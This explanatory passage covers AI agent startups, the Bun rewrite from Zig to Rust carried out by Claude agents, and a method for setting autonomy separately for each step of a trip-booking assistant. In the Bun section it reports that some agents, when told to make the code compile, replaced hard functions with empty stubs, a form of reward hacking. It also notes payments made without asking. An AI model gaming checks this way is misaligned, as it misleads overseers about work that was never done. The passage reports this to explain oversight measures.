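Inflection was the first of the well-funded startups to falter. In March 2024 Mustafa Suleyman and most of the staff left for Microsoft, where he took charge of its consumer AI products, including Copilot. Microsoft reportedly paid about $650 million, mainly for a licence to Inflection's models. The remaining company turned to business customers. Inflection had raised a large sum to train models, but its chatbot earned little and it had not released the assistant that was supposed to carry out tasks.

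Adept followed in June. David Luan, several other founders and part of the team joined Amazon, which also licensed some of Adept's technology. Adept said its original plan of both training its own general models and selling an agent to businesses would have required too much attention to fundraising. Reliable workflows for a few customers could not pay for competing with laboratories that had billions of dollars, so the company could become unable to continue even if its product worked. At Amazon, Luan led a new laboratory for agents, which released a browser-control model called Nova Act in March 2025.

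The smaller companies mostly narrowed what they offered:

- Lindy had customers specify a trigger, such as a new email, and the steps that should follow.
- AutoGPT became a platform on which users connect blocks, each of which does one job.
- HyperWrite remained chiefly a writing service.
- Garg went on from MultiOn to start another agent company, AGI, Inc.
- Imbue released Sculptor in 2025, a program for supervising several coding agents at once. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude, not on a model of Imbue's own.

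Lindy and AutoGPT made the most open-ended promises of 2023 but later moved closer to Adept's workflows. Imbue remained interested in supervision but dropped the expensive part of its work.

The large laboratories then released open-ended agents. Anthropic released a trial version of computer use in October 2024 and its coding agent, Claude Code, the following February. OpenAI released Operator in January 2025 and merged it into ChatGPT agent that July. These companies could improve the model and the product together, and they could survive a disappointing first version. The startups had correctly predicted what people would want agents to do, but they had to spend a lot of money while they waited for models that could do it.

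### Why coding came first

Developers who expected reliable agents within a year in 2023 were too optimistic, but they were right that coding would be among the first fields to have them. Programs are text, which suits a language model. Programmers keep earlier versions of their work, so most mistakes are easy to reverse. Most importantly, a computer can check much of the result, both when developers train the model and when customers use it.

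Suppose an agent gets a task right 60% of the time, and a check accepts every correct result and a share e of the wrong ones. If the agent keeps trying until something passes, the share of accepted results that are correct is

0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4e)

For the same model, this comes to 97% with a check that lets through 5% of wrong results and 75% with one that lets through half.

The best-documented example is a rewrite of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code outside a browser. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, had written it in the language Zig, and many of its crashes came from mistakes in handling memory. The compiler for Rust, another language, rejects code with many of these mistakes. But rewrites have a bad reputation. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes how a typical nine-month estimate becomes 18 months or more, because developers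 keep adding features to the old program that the new one then needs.

In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) reports that Claude converted 535,496 lines of Zig to Rust over 11 days in May 2026, with one engineer supervising. Up to 64 copies of the model worked at once. Sumner put the cost at about $165,000 at list prices and estimated that the work would have taken three engineers a year. He works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025, and he used a model it had not yet released.

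He spent about three hours working out with Claude how each pattern in Zig should look in Rust, and tried the process on three files before applying it to 1,448. One copy of Claude then wrote each file and two others looked for faults. The reviewers saw only the changes, not the writer's reasoning, and had instructions to assume the code was wrong.

When all the files had been written, none of the program worked yet. The compiler produced about 16,000 errors, which Sumner used as a list of tasks. Bun's own tests came next. They are in a different language from the program, so they could test the Rust version without being changed. On one system they made nearly 1.4 million checks. Two days after the first full test, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the new version after every test passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor.

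The agents also misbehaved in familiar ways. Some, when told to get the code to compile, replaced difficult functions with empty ones. This is the kind of reward hacking Chan and colleagues described, and it would have succeeded if compiling had been the only check. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it. Other agents shared a folder and used commands that undid one another's work, so he banned those commands. When tests risked exhausting the machine's memory, he imposed limits through the operating system because an instruction was not enough.

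In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026), Andrew Kelley, who leads the Zig project, asked why anyone should trust the tests to catch errors in a million new lines when they had missed so many in the old program. He is right that passing the tests doesn't prove the code correct. Sumner lists 19 faults that the rewrite introduced and his team later fixed. In one, a line that looked almost the same in both languages ran in every version of the Zig program but was left out of the Rust version that users receive.

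Still, 19 known faults is about one for every 28,000 lines of the original, and the new version also fixed 128 old bugs. The tests only had to show that the new program behaved like the old one, a narrower job than Kelley's question implies. Rust's compiler checked for memory errors that the tests had missed. The new version has also been heavily used. Claude Code has run on it since June, and Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust files in his copy of Claude Code.

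This was a semi-autonomous system in Mitchell and colleagues' terms. It saved 6,502 changes, too many for anyone to approve individually. Sumner supervised the process, corrected it when the results looked odd, and decided himself whether to merge the work. Until he merged it, he could have discarded all of it without affecting Bun's users.

### Travel, shopping and calendars in 2026

In June 2024 Martin Kon, the chief operating officer of the AI company Cohere, told CNBC that agents could start booking a plane ticket and expensing it. As of late 2026, they can do every step of that job. Handing it over completely is still a poor idea, for reasons that vary by task.

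Managing a calendar is the easiest task to give an agent, because it can use a programming interface, read back what it has entered and delete a mistake. Arranging a meeting with several people is harder, because they see each attempt, and if a mistake annoys a client, the agent can't undo that.

For shopping, a program can check the item, price and address before payment, and buyers can often return what they don't want. But a store may block an agent that is able to make the purchase, as users of Comet and Muse found at Amazon.

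Travel bookings are expensive, come with strict conditions and depend on personal taste. Test results are also less encouraging for travel than for coding. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents were inconsistent on airline tasks, though those tasks put the agent in the airline's role, so they are only a rough guide to booking for a passenger. In OpenAI's test, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to ask before 2% of payments. At that rate, a service that handles 100,000 trips a month, with one payment each, would make 2,000 payments a month without asking, unless the scaffold stopped them.

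The largest difference from Bun is that a good trip has no test suite. A program can check that the plane lands before the meeting, but not whether the traveller would pay $60 more to sleep until seven. A company's travel policy partly fills this gap by turning preferences into rules about price, airline and departure time. Agents should therefore do better with business travel than with family holidays, for which nobody has written such rules.

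### Setting the autonomy of each part

A designer doesn't have to choose one level of autonomy for the whole assistant. The following procedure sets it separately for each part of a task:

1. Divide the task wherever there is a result that someone could inspect.
2. Find out whether the action can be reversed, by whom, until when and at what price. An action that other people have already seen or relied on counts as only partly reversible.
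3. Look for a check that doesn't depend on the model's own report, and plant errors to measure what share of them it misses.
4. Estimate what an error costs after any refund or correction.
5. Measure the error rate over repeated runs and reworded requests, separately for each kind of case.

Let e be the error rate, m the share of errors that the automatic check misses, and L the cost of an error. Without a person, the expected loss is e × m × L. If the user would catch a share q of the remaining errors and asking her costs c, an approval is worth having when

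e × m × q × L > c

This is the earlier rule for when to ask, with the automatic check included. Suppose that q is 0.8 and c is $0.50, so an approval pays when the expected loss is above about $0.63. Tests of the trip assistant might give these results:

| Part of the trip | Can she reverse it? | Errors | Missed by the check | Cost of an error | Expected loss | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
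| Search for flights | Nothing changes | 4% | 25% | $5 | $0.05 | Works unattended |
| Choose a flight | Yes, until purchase | 15% | 100% | $60 | $9.00 | Suggests, and she chooses |
| Buy the ticket | No | 5% | 10% | $420 | $2.10 | Buys after approval |
| Add it to the calendar | Yes | 1% | 10% | $420 | $0.42 | Acts, then shows her |
| Draft the expense report | Yes | 3% | 5% | $15 | $0.02 | Works unattended |

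The user's input matters most in the choice of flight because no program can check her preferences, even though the choice changes nothing by itself. She can choose the flight and approve the purchase on the same screen. The calendar entry is easy to delete, but a wrong time could make her miss the plane, so the table lists the whole fare as the cost of an error. The entry is safe to automate only because a program can compare it with the booking.

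Some decisions should stay with the user regardless of the expected loss. Submitting an expense report might have an expected loss of a few cents, but she certifies to her employer that the claim is true. She should also decide whether to send an email to a client, which the agent can leave as a draft.

The averages in the table are usable only if the agent performs consistently. Suppose two-thirds of trips are simple returns, on which the agent makes 1% of purchases wrongly, and the rest have connections, on which it makes 13% wrongly. The average error rate is 5%, but the expected loss is $0.42 on a simple return and $5.46 on a trip with connections. On these figures, the agent could buy simple returns without asking. If the designer can find no pattern in the errors, the user needs to approve every trip.

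Even for simple return trips, the designer should keep requiring the user's approval until the agent has completed about 300 faultless runs on that kind of trip, as the earlier test required. If the model changes or the booking site is redesigned, the designer should restore the approval step and start the count again. If the airline cancels her flight home on Wednesday evening, none of the measured rates apply, so the agent should find the alternatives and leave the rebooking to her.
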